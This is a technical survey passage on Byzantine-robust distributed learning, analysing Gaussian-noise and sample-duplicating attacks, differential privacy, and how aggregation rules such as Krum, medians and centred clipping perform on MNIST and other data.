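Liu and colleagues report that the method withstood a malicious majority in image classification. Their convergence proof assumes i.i.d. data and a strongly convex error function, so it does not cover neural networks. The basic version uses one worker's update per round, so like Krum it loses the benefit of averaging. The server must also know a lower bound on the fraction of honest workers. At the end, each worker has to test the listed models on its own data to find a good one.

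## Gaussian noise that looks like honest noise

Noise with σ_a = 200 is easy to resist because it is far from anything an honest worker sends. An attacker can make the noise harder to notice by centring it on the honest average or by making it small. The attacker can also hide among honest workers that add Gaussian noise to protect their data.

### Noise centred on the honest average

Suppose each Byzantine worker sends mⱼ = ḡ + zⱼ, where ḡ is the average of the honest messages and zⱼ is fresh zero-mean noise. The mean of all n messages is then

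mean = ḡ + (1/n) Σ zⱼ, summing over the B Byzantine workers

The noise per coordinate is σ_a√B/n, the same as for noise centred on zero, but the honest part no longer shrinks by the factor R/n. The average stays unbiased and only its variance grows, so the server's step is better on average than under noise centred on zero. An attacker needs no knowledge of the honest messages to send noise centred on zero.

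Wu, Ling and colleagues (2019), in *Federated Variance-Reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent with Robustness to Byzantine Attacks*, tested this version with 50 honest and 20 Byzantine workers and a noise variance of 30. That makes σ_a about 5.5 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 5.5 × √20 / 70, or about 0.35, to each coordinate of the mean. They trained a small neural network on MNIST for 15,000 rounds. Workers sent the gradient for a single image, the average gradient over a batch of 50, or a gradient corrected by SAGA. Under SAGA, a worker stores the latest gradient for each of its images. To correct a new gradient, it subtracts the stored gradient for the same image and adds the average of all the stored ones, which removes much of the within-worker variation.

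| Message | Mean, no attack | Mean, Gaussian attack | Geometric median, no attack | Geometric median, Gaussian attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One image | 97.0% | 36.3% | 92.3% | 92.5% |
| Batch of 50 | 98.6% | 36.3% | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| SAGA | 96.5% | 14.5% | 96.3% | 96.4% |

Noise of 0.35 ruined the plain mean, even though it is much smaller than the 24.5 of earlier examples. At the step size of 0.1 used for single images, it would move each weight about 4.3 from its starting point over 15,000 rounds if nothing pulled it back. Variance reduction didn't help the mean because it removes the honest workers' noise but not the attackers'. The attack didn't reduce the geometric median's accuracy. The rule itself lowers accuracy to 92.3% with single images, and either larger batches or SAGA nearly eliminates that loss.

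The noise was still detectable after centring because it put attackers' messages much farther from the honest average than honest messages are. On IJCNN1, where the model has only 22 parameters, an attacker's message lies about √(22 × 30) ≈ 26 from that average. Wu and colleagues report a variance of around 0.1 for honest single-sample messages, which puts them only about 0.3 away.

Noise in the honest gradients does help an attacker that pushes the model in a chosen direction. When the Byzantine workers sent the honest average multiplied by −3, training with the geometric median reached 0.03% accuracy with single-image gradients, 90.3% with batches and 86.4% with SAGA.

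### Noise small enough to hide

A noise vector's length is about σ_a√d, so noise that looks harmless in each coordinate can be large overall. With σ_a = 0.1 and the 7,840 parameters of softmax regression, a noise message has a length of about 8.9. Six such messages among 20 add a vector of length 1.1 to the plain mean, which can exceed the length of the honest average late in training. But the noise cancels over time. In the one-parameter model with η = 0.1, σ_a = 0.1 keeps the parameter about 0.003 from its best value, compared with about 6.7 for σ_a = 200.

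To be hard to detect, the noise has to resemble the honest workers' own variation. Let h again be the standard deviation of an honest gradient in one coordinate. If 6 of 20 workers centre their noise on the honest average, the variance of the plain mean around the true gradient is

h²/14 + 6σ_a²/400 = 0.071h² + 0.015σ_a²

At σ_a = h, an attacker's message is about as far from the centre as an honest one, and the variance rises by 21%, about the same as if the server had 11.6 honest workers instead of 14. Doubling the variance requires σ_a = 2.2h, which makes the attacker's squared distance from the centre nearly five times that of an honest worker. Increasing the variance tenfold requires σ_a = 6.5h, which makes the squared distance 43 times as large as an honest worker's. Real gradients vary in length far more than normal noise does, so an attacker can raise σ_a somewhat above h without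 standing out, but messages that seriously harm the mean will stand out.

Krum is an exception, and a surprising one, because very small noise can hurt it more than very large noise. Suppose the six attackers centre their noise on zero and make σ_a much smaller than h. Their messages form a tight cluster near zero. Each has five neighbours at almost no distance and seven honest ones at a squared distance of about ‖g‖² + dh², where g is the true gradient. Two honest messages are about 2dh² apart. Working through the scores shows that Krum picks one of the attackers' messages whenever

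‖g‖² < 2.4 dh²

The server then hardly moves, while a plain mean would still take 70% of its normal step. The condition becomes easier to meet as training approaches the optimum, because g shrinks and the sampling noise usually does not. Varma and colleagues' attack, which sends slightly negative multiples of the honest average, used the same kind of cluster, but here the attackers don't need to know the honest messages.

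### When honest workers add the noise

Gradients can reveal the data behind them. Differential privacy limits this leak by making a worker's message almost equally likely whether or not any one sample is in its data. For every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one sample, and every set S of possible messages, it requires

P(message from D is in S) ≤ e^ε · P(message from D′ is in S) + p

A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and p is a small probability of failure (the privacy literature calls it δ). A worker usually meets the requirement by clipping gradients to a maximum length G and adding normal noise to its message. Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD*, use a standard deviation per coordinate of

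σ_p = 2G √(2 ln(1.25/p)) / (bε)

for one round with batch size b. With p = 10⁻⁶, the noise vector is about 10.6√d/(bε) times as long as the longest gradient that clipping allows. For softmax regression with batches of 32 and ε = 1, that is 29 times. Every honest message now looks much like the output of a Gaussian attacker.

A plain mean over many workers averages much of this noise away, but a robust rule also has to tell honest messages from false ones. Krum's weakness to small noise becomes almost permanent, because σ_p² adds to h² in the condition above. Guerraoui and colleagues study the general problem through a condition that Blanchard and colleagues' resilience proofs rely on:

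√(honest variance + dσ_p²) / ‖true gradient‖ ≤ k

The constant k depends on the rule and on the numbers of workers. For Krum and the median, the condition can hold only if the batch size grows at least in proportion to √(nd). For minimum-diameter averaging, which averages the n − B messages that lie closest together, it fails once the Byzantine fraction exceeds

Cb / (8√d + Cb), where C = ε/√(ln(1.25/p))

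In the softmax example this limit is about 1.2%, or one attacker among 84 workers. For ResNet-50, an image model with 25.6 million parameters, Guerraoui and colleagues estimate that the batch size would have to exceed 5,000.

Their experiments used minimum-diameter averaging on a model with only 69 parameters, and 5 of the 11 workers were attackers. The attackers sent either a slightly shifted or a slightly reversed version of the honest gradient. The middle column of the table gives the results of the noise formula at ε = 1, the upper limit of the analysis. Stronger privacy would raise all three values in proportion.

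| Batch size | Noise length relative to the longest gradient | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.8 | Privacy noise hampers training even without an attack |
| 50 | 1.8 | Training tolerates noise or an attack, but suffers under both |
| 500 | 0.18 | Training tolerates both together |

Privacy and robustness are therefore compatible in a small model, but together they require ten times as many samples per round as either needs alone. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) also concludes that privacy noise violates the condition, so the earlier guarantees no longer apply. Training may still succeed, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues make this point in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning* (2023) and replace the condition with a bound on the training error itself.

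### How the cost depends on the number of parameters

Allouah and colleagues assume that the server follows the procedure but may try to read the workers' data, so each worker must add its own noise. If each worker has m samples and ζ² bounds the between-worker variation, no algorithm can guarantee an error below the order of

d/(ε²nm²) + (B/n) · 1/(ε²m²) + (B/n) · ζ²

ignoring logarithmic factors. The first term is the price of privacy and the last the price of robustness. The middle term appears only when a server wants both. It is B/d times the first, so with 6 attackers and 7,840 parameters it hardly matters.

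Reaching this bound requires a rule suited to noise that spreads evenly over all directions. For 14 honest workers with privacy noise σ_p, the total spread over 7,840 coordinates is about 7,840σ_p², but the spread along any single direction is at most about 600σ_p². The usual guarantees for the median and the geometric median depend on the total spread. Their known bounds have an extra factor of d in the middle term, which makes that term B times as large as the first term. Allouah and colleagues propose smallest maximum eigenvalue averaging (SMEA), which averages the n − B messages whose largest spread in any one direction is smallest. With momentum on the workers, SMEA matches the lower bound up to a logarithmic factor for strongly convex error functions.

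SMEA is impractical in its basic form. With 20 workers and 6 attackers, the server would have to examine 38,760 subsets, and the computation for each can grow with d³. In *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness*, Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026) point to a variant that needs less computation, the Covariance Bound Agnostic Filter.

They also study how privacy noise affects the generalisation error, the gap between a model's error on its training data and on new data. They find that in the worst case this gap first grows with the noise, because the noise makes the robust rule's output less stable. The gap shrinks again once the noise is strong enough that attackers can no longer tell whether a given sample is in the data. Heavy noise still raises the training error, so a small gap does not mean the model is accurate.

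If the workers trust the server with their unprotected messages, the server can apply the robust rule to clean messages and add noise afterwards, as *DP-BREM* (2023) proposes. But changing one worker's data can move a robust aggregate further than it would move a mean, and hiding a larger change takes more noise. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2026) reduces each worker's influence by having the server blend its previous published aggregate into every message before combining them. The method hides a worker's entire dataset, not just one sample. In the paper's lower bound, Byzantine workers multiply the error due to privacy by 1 + B/n, which is less than 1.5, and add a separate error term for differences between workers.

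### Screening messages with the known noise distribution

A server that knows σ_p can also turn the privacy noise into a test. Xiang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Differentially Private and Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning*, use small batches of 16 so that noise dominates every honest message, the opposite of the large batches that Guerraoui and colleagues' condition calls for. An honest message should then look like d independent draws from N(0, σ_p²). The server rejects a message unless its squared length lies within

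σ_p²d ± 3σ_p²√(2d)

For 7,840 parameters, this allows a deviation of only 4.8%. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the distribution of the message's coordinates with the normal curve and rejects the message if the fit is too poor. At the 5% significance level used, the test would also reject about one honest message in 20.

These tests stop noise that is too strong or too weak, including the near-zero cluster that defeats Krum, but not noise drawn from N(0, σ_p²). An attacker who sends such noise does limited damage. If 6 of 20 workers send only this noise, a plain mean has the same signal-to-noise ratio as a mean over 14²/20 = 9.8 honest workers.

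A message can pass both tests and still be dangerous, because neither test depends on which coordinate holds which value. Suppose every attacker adds up the R honest messages, reverses the sign and divides by √R. The sum of R independent noise vectors has variance Rσ_p², so the division restores the expected σ_p². Yet more than √R attackers sending this vector will reverse the sign of a plain mean. Four are enough against 14 honest workers, and six turn the sum of all messages into −0.6 times the honest sum.

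The server therefore also needs information about direction. In Xiang, Wang and colleagues' method, it computes its own gradient from two labelled samples per class (20 images for MNIST). It scores each message by the inner product of the message with that gradient, sums each worker's scores over the rounds, and averages only the messages from the highest-scoring workers. The method requires a known lower bound on the fraction of honest workers.

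With this second stage, accuracy on MNIST under a Gaussian attack was 86% at ε = 0.125, whether 40% or 60% of the workers were Byzantine. An earlier sign-based method reached 43% with only 10% Byzantine workers and weaker privacy (ε = 0.4). The experiments kept the number of honest workers at 20 and added attackers, so raising the Byzantine fraction did not reduce the amount of honest data.

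## The sample-duplicating attack and the class distribution it produces

In the sample-duplicating attack, the Byzantine workers all copy the message of one honest worker k in every round:

mⱼ = mₖ for every Byzantine worker j

The server receives this message B + 1 times, so worker k's data counts B + 1 times in a plain average. Peng and colleagues named the attack for this effect, since copying the message amounts to duplicating the worker's samples.

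### What the attackers need to know

To copy honest worker k, the Byzantine workers must intercept or reproduce its message each round. To reproduce it exactly, they need worker k's data and its random choice of batch. They don't need the other honest messages, the aggregation rule or the number of Byzantine workers. Because the server waits for all messages, they have time to read worker k's message before sending their own. If they see it too late, they can send its message from the previous round, which represents the same data at almost the same parameters.

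The Byzantine workers also have to agree on whom to copy. If each one instead copied a random honest worker, chosen anew in every round, the copies would represent all honest workers equally on average, and the expected mean would equal the honest average. *Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Stochastic Optimization with Robust Aggregation Rules* (2022) uses a random version like this under the name "sample-duplicating". Its workers exchange models with their neighbours without a server, and each Byzantine worker sends a model chosen at random from those in its neighbourhood. This did no harm to some of the methods tested, but that is weak evidence about an attack with a fixed target.

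### Where the attack comes from

The name "sample-duplicating" comes from Peng and colleagues' September 2020 paper on federated learning, but two earlier papers had already used the attack without naming it. In the version of *RSA* published in 2019, after a 2018 preprint, Li and colleagues had every Byzantine worker send worker 1's message in their test on heterogeneous data. In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Stochastic Optimization over Static and Time-Varying Networks* (May 2020), Peng, Li and Ling had six Byzantine workers copy the model of one randomly chosen honest worker. Qing Ling co-authored all three papers.

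Karimireddy and colleagues arrived at the same attack after noticing that robust rules could neglect rare classes even without an attacker. They designed the attack, which they call mimic, to make balanced data look imbalanced. They present it as new, although they cite *RSA* as a defence.

Later papers mostly keep the fixed target. *Stochastic Alternating Direction Method of Multipliers for Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2021) repeats Li and colleagues' test design. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Stochastic Optimization with Stochastic Gradient Noise-Independent Learning Error* (2023) applies the attack to models sent between neighbours and uses it only on non-i.i.d. data, as Peng and colleagues did.

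The word "mimic" has since acquired a second meaning. *Heterogeneity-calibrated Byzantine-robust distributed composite quantile regression* (Wu and Shi, 2026) tests a "heterogeneity-mimic attack" in which the attackers compute a new message instead of copying an honest one. In each coordinate, they start from the median of the honest messages and move 0.9 standard deviations towards the honest mean. This resembles an earlier attack called "A Little Is Enough", which shifts the honest mean by a small multiple of the honest standard deviation. The results for the heterogeneity-mimic attack therefore provide little evidence about duplication.

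### The effective class distribution

The standard example has 30 workers, three for each of the ten MNIST digits. The six workers that held two of the digits (8 and 9 in Peng, Li and Ling's experiment) are Byzantine. The other 24 are honest and hold the remaining eight digits, so each of these digits makes up 3/24 = 12.5% of the honest data.

Suppose the attackers copy a worker that holds sevens. Nine of the 30 messages now come from sevens: three from the honest workers that hold them and six copies. The effective class distribution, meaning the share of each class in the data that a plain average represents, becomes

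- 9/30 = 30% for the copied digit
- 3/30 = 10% for each of the seven other remaining digits
- 0% for the two missing digits

The copied worker's own 2,000 or so images have a weight of 7/30, or 23%, because its message arrives seven times. In general, the share of a class c under duplication is

effective share of c = (1 − δ) × share among honest workers + δ × share in worker k's data

The next table applies this formula to the published experiments. The values for Karimireddy and colleagues' experiments are approximate because some of their workers may hold samples of two digits.

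| Experiment | Byzantine workers | Copied class, honest data | Copied class, under attack | Each other remaining class, under attack | Accuracy ceiling as stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, MNIST | 6 of 30 | 12.5% | 30% | 10% | 0.8 |
| Peng and colleagues, MNIST | 3 of 30 | 11.1% | 20% | 10% | 0.9 |
| Peng and colleagues, COVTYPE | 3 of 21 | 16.7% | 28.6% | 14.3% | 0.86 |
| Li and colleagues, MNIST | 4 of 20 | 12.5% | 30% | 10% | 0.8 |
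| Li and colleagues, MNIST | 8 of 20 | 16.7% | 50% | 10% | 0.6 |
| Karimireddy and colleagues, MNIST | 5 of 25 | 10% | 28% | 8% | none |

COVTYPE is a dataset of forest plots in seven classes, one for each type of tree cover. When 4 of the 20 workers are Byzantine, Li and colleagues' test produces the same distribution as the standard example, since both have a Byzantine fraction of 0.2 and lose two digits. When 8 are Byzantine, the copied digit accounts for half of all messages.

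These shares describe a plain average. A robust rule may give the copied worker more or less weight than its number of messages implies.

### The accuracy ceiling

The standard example reduces accuracy in two ways. First, no honest worker has an image of an 8 or a 9, so the model can't learn to recognise these digits. They make up about a fifth of the test images, which limits accuracy to about 0.8. The limit would be the same if the six workers sent Gaussian noise or switched off. The second harm comes from copying, which affects only how far accuracy falls below this limit.

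The missing digits don't count as an error in the theory. Li and colleagues argue that a Byzantine worker can always withhold its data, so a server can at most aim for the best model for the honest workers' data. Peng and colleagues define the goal the same way. The copied digit's 30% should therefore be compared with 12.5%, its share among honest workers.

The digits 8 and 9 are missing because the Byzantine workers hold all the images of them, which Peng, Li and Ling say they arranged deliberately. Each digit is held by three of the 30 workers. If six workers had been picked at random to be Byzantine, the chance of losing a given digit would have been about 0.5%, and the chance of losing any digit about 5%. Karimireddy and colleagues avoid the problem by dividing all the training images among the honest workers, so their results measure duplication without any loss of classes.

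The stated ceilings are also approximate. MNIST's test set contains 974 eights and 1,009 nines among its 10,000 images, so losing these two digits gives a ceiling of 80.2%. Losing 1 and 2 would give 78.3%, and losing 5 and 6 would give 81.5%.

The stated ceiling of 0.86 for COVTYPE is a poor approximation. It is 6/7, which assumes that all seven classes are equally common in the test data. Peng and colleagues list 11,340 training and 565,892 test samples, which are the sizes of the dataset's standard split. In that split the training classes are equal in size, but lodgepole pine makes up almost half of the test set and the rarest class about 0.1%. The ceiling would be about 50% if the Byzantine workers held lodgepole pine and 99.9% if they held the rarest class. An accuracy on COVTYPE is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which class was missing.

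Duplication may account for only part of the gap between a result and the ceiling. Softmax regression classifies about 92% of MNIST's test images correctly when trained on all ten digits. At the same accuracy on eight digits, it would reach about 0.92 × 0.8 = 0.74, or slightly more because eight digits are easier to tell apart than ten. A result of 0.70 in the standard example would be ten points below the ceiling, but duplication would explain only about four of them. The cleanest comparison would be a run in which the same six workers send nothing.

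### The bias of a plain average

Let ḡ again be the average of the R honest messages, including worker k's own. With B copies of mₖ, the mean of all n messages is

mean = (R · ḡ + B · mₖ)/n = ḡ + δ(mₖ − ḡ)

The attack moves the mean a fraction δ of the way from the honest average to the copied message. In the standard example this is one fifth of the way. The formula is the same whether the messages are gradients, momentum or whole models. For gradients, averaging over the random batches gives the bias

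bias = δ(∇fₖ(x) − ∇f(x))

The attackers cannot make this bias arbitrarily large because worker k's message is honest. In softmax regression, no gradient is longer than about 40, so ∇fₖ and ∇f are at most 80 apart and the bias is no longer than 0.2 × 80 = 16. Gaussian noise has no such limit, but it partly cancels over many rounds. The bias from duplication points towards the same worker's data in every round, so a smaller step size does not remove it.

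If the data are i.i.d., ∇fₖ and ∇f differ only by chance variation between the workers' samples, so the bias nearly vanishes. Peng and colleagues therefore apply the attack only to non-i.i.d. data.

The bias also has a simple interpretation. The expected mean is the gradient of a reweighted error function,

(1 − δ) f(x) + δ fₖ(x)

so plain averaging trains the model properly, but on data in which worker k's samples are too common. How far this moves the best model depends on how well one model can fit everyone's data. If x* is the best model for the honest workers and every worker's error function has curvature of at least μ, the best model for the reweighted data lies within

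δ‖∇fₖ(x*)‖ / μ

of x*. If x* already fits worker k's data perfectly, then ∇fₖ(x*) = 0 and duplication doesn't move the optimum at all. Karimireddy and colleagues argue that models with many more parameters than the data require come close to this case, because they can fit all workers' data at once.

Bayes' rule roughly estimates the damage to a model that can't separate the classes perfectly. In the standard example, the honest data contain as many sevens as ones. The attack makes sevens three times as common as ones, so a flexible model trained to convergence triples the odds of a 7 against a 1 for every image. A correctly classified test image of a 1 becomes misclassified only if the honest model would have given the 1 between 50% and 75% of the probability it assigned to the two digits, and most MNIST images are clearer than that. With 8 of 20 Byzantine workers, the odds increase fivefold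 and the range widens to between 50% and 83%.

An experiment by Karimireddy and colleagues supports the conclusion that the bias does little damage to a plain average. They trained a small convolutional network for 600 rounds with 5 of 25 workers copying. The plain average reached 93.20% accuracy on i.i.d. data and 92.73% on data split by digit. Copying causes almost no bias on i.i.d. data, so the first figure is a reasonable reference for the second. The difference is about half a point, and the standard deviations across the three runs were 0.21 and 0.32 points.

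### Copying a message is noisier than copying data

Peng and colleagues describe the attack as duplicating samples, which is exact for the expected gradient but not for the sampling noise. If six attackers had worker k's data and each computed an honest gradient on its own random batch, the bias would be the same, but the 30 messages would contain 30 independent draws of noise. If one honest gradient has variance h² in a coordinate, the mean of the messages would have variance h²/30, or 0.033h².

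When the attackers copy the message itself, they copy its noise too. One random draw then has a weight of 7/30 and the other 23 draws have a weight of 1/30 each, so the variance is

(7² + 23) h² / 30² = 0.08h²

This variance is 2.4 times as high as with copied data, and about as high as for an average over 12.5 honest workers, whereas ignoring the six attackers would leave 24. Copying therefore adds noise even on i.i.d. data, where it causes no bias, but the increase is modest and the noise cancels over time. The two versions of the attack become more alike with larger batches, and are identical if workers compute gradients on all their data.

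Attackers with copied data would send the server similar messages, while attackers that copy the message would send identical ones, which might let the server detect them.

### The choice of target

For a plain average, the most damaging worker to copy is the one whose gradient lies farthest from the honest average. The bound ζ² on between-worker variation applies only to the average squared distance, so a single worker can be much farther away than ζ. In the extreme case, one worker has unusual data and the other R − 1 have identical data. The unusual worker's gradient can then be up to √(R − 1) · ζ from the average, which is 4.8ζ for 24 honest workers. Copying any of the other 23 would produce a bias only 1/23 as large. When the data is split evenly by digit, every worker's data is unusual, so the choice matters less. Li and colleagues use worker 1, and Peng, Li and Ling pick a worker at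 random.

Karimireddy and colleagues note that any fixed honest worker can serve as the target, but they also give a rule for choosing one. For about one pass through the data, the attackers watch all honest messages and compute the direction z in which these vary most. They then choose the worker whose messages, added up over this period, reach farthest along z in either direction:

k = the honest worker i with the largest |Σₜ z · mᵢ,ₜ|

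Here mᵢ,ₜ is worker i's message in round t. In each later round, their procedure selects the honest message that reaches farthest along z, so the copied worker can change while the copies keep pushing in the same direction. This version needs much more knowledge than basic copying because the attackers have to read every honest message to find z and select the target.

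## Why robust rules can do worse than the average under duplication

Copying moves a plain average a fixed fraction δ of the way towards the copied message. It can move a robust rule much further, because these rules give more influence to messages that are similar to many others. Similarity is a sensible sign of honesty when data are i.i.d., but when workers hold different data, honest messages differ, and attackers can gain influence by sending one message several times. *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity* (2025) notes that the median, the geometric median, the trimmed mean and Krum all rely heavily on honest workers having similar data.

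### Neglected workers without an attack

These rules can go wrong even without an attack. Karimireddy and colleagues give the example of workers that each hold either +1 or −1. Suppose 11 of 21 honest workers send +1 and 10 send −1. Their average is 1/21, or about 0.05. The median is the 11th value in order, which is +1, and for numbers on a line the geometric median is the same. Krum, set to tolerate no Byzantine workers, returns the message with the smallest sum of squared distances to its 19 nearest neighbours. A +1 has ten neighbours at distance zero and nine at a squared distance of 4, so its sum is 36, while the sum for a −1 is 40. All three rules therefore return +1, even though almost half of the workers sent −1.

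Now suppose that only 20 workers are honest, ten sending +1 and ten sending -1, and the 21st is Byzantine and copies a +1. The server receives the same 21 messages as before, but the honest average is now zero. The mean is off by 0.05, and the three robust rules are off by 1.

In their paper on learning from history, Karimireddy and colleagues call such rules "middle-seekers". They prove that on some simple convex problems, plain averaging converges to the optimum while the median, the geometric median and Krum do not, however many workers there are and even if all are honest. This can happen even when the messages don't form two groups. For example, values with density 3/x⁴ for x ≥ 1 have a mean of 1.5 but a median of about 1.26. Rare large values raise the mean and barely affect the median, so the difference remains however many samples are drawn.

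In the bucketing paper, Karimireddy and colleagues measured the effect on MNIST without any Byzantine workers. They kept about half as many images of each digit as of the one before, so the most common digit had about 500 times as many images as the rarest. They then either mixed the images across the workers or sorted them by digit, and trained for 4,500 rounds.

| Rule | Accuracy, i.i.d. | Accuracy, non-i.i.d. |
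|---|---|---|
| Mean | 98.79% | 98.75% |
| Krum | 97.95% | 89.90% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 97.72% | 80.36% |
| Geometric median | 98.62% | 82.60% |
| Centred clipping | 98.78% | 98.78% |

Sorting the images did not reduce accuracy for the mean or centred clipping, but it reduced accuracy for the other three rules by between 8 and 17 points. These drops understate the harm because the test images had the same imbalance. A model that recognises only the two most common digits scores 75% on them, and one that recognises only the three most common scores about 88%. Karimireddy and colleagues therefore interpret the results as models learning two or three digits and ignoring the rest. On a test set with equal numbers of each digit, a model that recognises only three digits would score about 30%.

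Their earlier paper found a similar failure on i.i.d. data when each of 16 workers computed its gradient from a single image. Each gradient then represents only one digit, so in any one round the workers behave as if they held different data. The median and the geometric median stopped at 75% accuracy, the share of the two most common digits. Larger batches solve the problem on i.i.d. data because each batch mixes digits, but they don't solve it on data split by digit. The trimmed mean avoided the 75% limit in that test, but it may simply have been averaging, because Karimireddy and colleagues define it as cutting a fraction δ of the values from each end, and δ is zero when no worker is Byzantine.

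### Eight digits as eight directions

A simplified version of the standard example with 30 workers shows what copying adds. In this version, the gradient for each of the eight remaining digits is a unit vector with a 1 in that digit's coordinate and 0 in the other seven. Six attackers copy a worker that holds sevens, so the server receives nine identical messages for the digit 7 and three for each of the other seven digits. Each coordinate of the aggregate is then the weight the rule gives to the corresponding digit.

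| Rule | Weight on the copied digit | Weight on each other digit | Distance from the honest average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest average | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Mean | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Geometric median | 0.41 | 0.084 | 0.31 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.167 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 0 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Krum | 1 | 0 | 0.94 |

Krum adds up each message's squared distances to its 30 − 6 − 2 = 22 nearest neighbours. Two messages for the same digit are at distance zero, and two for different digits are at a squared distance of 2. The scores are

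copied digit: 8 × 0 + 14 × 2 = 28

any other digit: 2 × 0 + 20 × 2 = 40

Krum therefore returns only the gradient for sevens. Without the copies, all eight digits would tie, so even one attacker would be enough to break the tie.

The trimmed mean cuts six values from each end of every coordinate and averages the remaining 18. The coordinate for sevens has nine ones and 21 zeros. Trimming removes six of each, which leaves three ones among 18 values, an average of 0.167. Every other digit's coordinate has only three ones among 30 values, and the cut at the top removes them all as outliers. The resulting aggregate points in the same direction as Krum's but is one sixth as long.

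The coordinate-wise median returns zero in a coordinate unless about half of the values there are ones. Nine out of 30 is too few, so the median ignores the copied digit as well, and the server's model does not change. Without the copies, the median would still return zero, and so would a trimmed mean that cuts six from each end of the 24 honest values. With the copies, the trimmed mean moves the model in a false direction.

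The geometric median weighs the digits correctly when there are no copies, because all eight then pull equally. Copies upset this balance by more than their number. *FedSECA* (2024) writes out the weight that a message receives in each pass of Weiszfeld's algorithm:

weight of mᵢ ∝ 1 / max(ε, ‖v − mᵢ‖)

Here v is the current estimate, and the small number ε prevents division by zero. If v starts at the mean, it is 0.75 away from the nine messages for sevens and 0.98 away from each of the others. The nearer messages get more weight, so v moves towards them, and they get even more weight in the next pass. The weight on sevens, the copied digit, rises from 0.30 to 0.36, 0.39 and 0.40, and settles at 0.41. Sevens then count nearly five times as much as any other digit, compared with three times under the mean.

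With more attackers, the geometric median can exclude the other digits entirely. In Li and colleagues' setting with 8 of 20 workers Byzantine, ten messages come from the copied digit and two from each of five others. At the copied message, the other ten messages have a combined pull of only about 7.7 because they pull in different directions. The ten identical messages can offset a pull of up to ten, so the geometric median is exactly the copied message. The mean would still give the other digits half the weight.

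None of this violates the rules' guarantees, which allow an error proportional to the spread of the honest messages. Here, the honest messages' average squared distance from their own average is 0.875, and Krum's squared error is the same. The ratio is therefore 1, below the worst case, which Bareilles and colleagues calculated to be at least 1.4 for these numbers of workers. The mean has no finite guarantee, but its ratio here is 0.04.

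### After the copied digit has been learned

The unit vectors describe a single round in which all digits are equally far from being learned. In real training, a digit's gradient shrinks as the model gets better at recognising it. Suppose the model already recognises sevens, so all nine messages for them are close to zero while the others still have length 1.

The mean then gives 0 for sevens and 0.10 for each other digit. This is the honest average scaled to 80% of its length, so the copies only slow training down. The geometric median, however, stays at zero. The nine messages near zero can hold it there against a pull of up to nine, and the other 21 messages have a combined pull of only 3√7, or about 7.9. If the attackers had sent nothing, only three messages would have held it at zero, and training would have continued. Krum's scores are 14 for a seven and 31 for any other digit, so it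 also returns a message close to zero, and it would do so even without the copies.

In practice, training would probably slow down rather than stop. Real gradients rarely vanish. They also overlap, because different digits share pixels and the early layers of a neural network, so a step that helps one digit can help another. The overlap also means that the median of real gradients is not exactly zero. Workers draw different batches, so their gradients for the same digit differ, whereas copies are identical. This favours the copied message over other honest messages for its digit. The calculation also assumes a fixed target. Attackers that switch to a digit the model has not yet learned would harm the mean more, but might let a model trained with a robust rule learn several digits in turn.

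### Why centred clipping holds up

Suppose centred clipping starts from zero in the unit-vector example. Every message is then at distance 1 from the starting point. If the radius τ is at least 1, the rule leaves all the messages alone and returns the mean. If τ is smaller, it shortens each message by the same factor, and one step gives

τ × mean = (0.30τ for the copied digit, 0.10τ for each other digit)

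In both cases, the proportions are the same as in the mean. Centred clipping weights a message by its distance from the starting point, so a message gains nothing by agreeing with others. A message for a rare digit counts as much as any other message at the same distance.

Whether the rule treats messages equally depends on its starting point. The server normally starts from the previous aggregate, which already leans towards the copied digit. If the radius τ is too small, the rule then shortens messages for the other digits more because they are farther away. If the 30 messages stayed the same from round to round, a radius of 0.5 would gradually move the aggregate to the geometric median, which puts a weight of 0.41 on sevens. A radius larger than the differences between honest messages avoids this, and can still be small enough to stop strong Gaussian noise, whose messages are far longer.

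Karimireddy and colleagues used a clipping radius of 10 in their tests without momentum. They attribute the rule's good results to its proven guarantee, but their copying test had twice the Byzantine fraction that the guarantee covers. A simpler explanation is that most honest gradients were shorter than 10 or not much longer, so the rule behaved almost like a plain average. They report that honest gradients had lengths of roughly the same order even when workers held different digits. If one digit's gradients had been much longer than the rest, clipping would have reduced that digit's weight.

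### The rules under copying

The most direct test of these predictions is the MNIST experiment in which 5 of 25 workers copied and the plain average lost only about half a point. Karimireddy and colleagues also ran it with the robust rules. The ± figures are standard deviations between runs.

| Rule | Accuracy, i.i.d. | Accuracy, non-i.i.d. |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 93.20% ± 0.21 | 92.73% ± 0.32 |
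| Centred clipping | 93.16% ± 0.22 | 91.53% ± 0.06 |
| Geometric median | 92.92% ± 0.25 | 78.93% ± 9.27 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 90.80% ± 0.12 | 64.27% ± 3.70 |
| Krum | 90.36% ± 0.25 | 37.33% ± 6.78 |

On data split by digit, the rules ranked in the order that the unit-vector example predicts from their distance to the honest average. The mean came first, with centred clipping only about one point behind. The size of the gap between the mean and the geometric median is less certain, because the geometric median's results varied by nine points between runs.

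Copying did little damage on i.i.d. data, even to Krum, which probably chose the copied message in most rounds there too. With 25 workers, Krum scores each message by adding up the distances to its 18 nearest neighbours. Five of those distances are zero for the copied message, so only 13 add to its score, compared with 18 for any other honest message. But with i.i.d. data one honest gradient is about as good as another, and Krum returns a single gradient even without an attack.

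Krum's 37% on the split data is higher than the example implies. If Krum had followed one digit throughout training, the model would have learned to label every image as that digit and scored about 10%. A score of 37% is equivalent to getting nearly four digits right, so Krum must have followed several. This may be because the attackers' procedure can copy different workers in different rounds. Some workers may also have held two digits.

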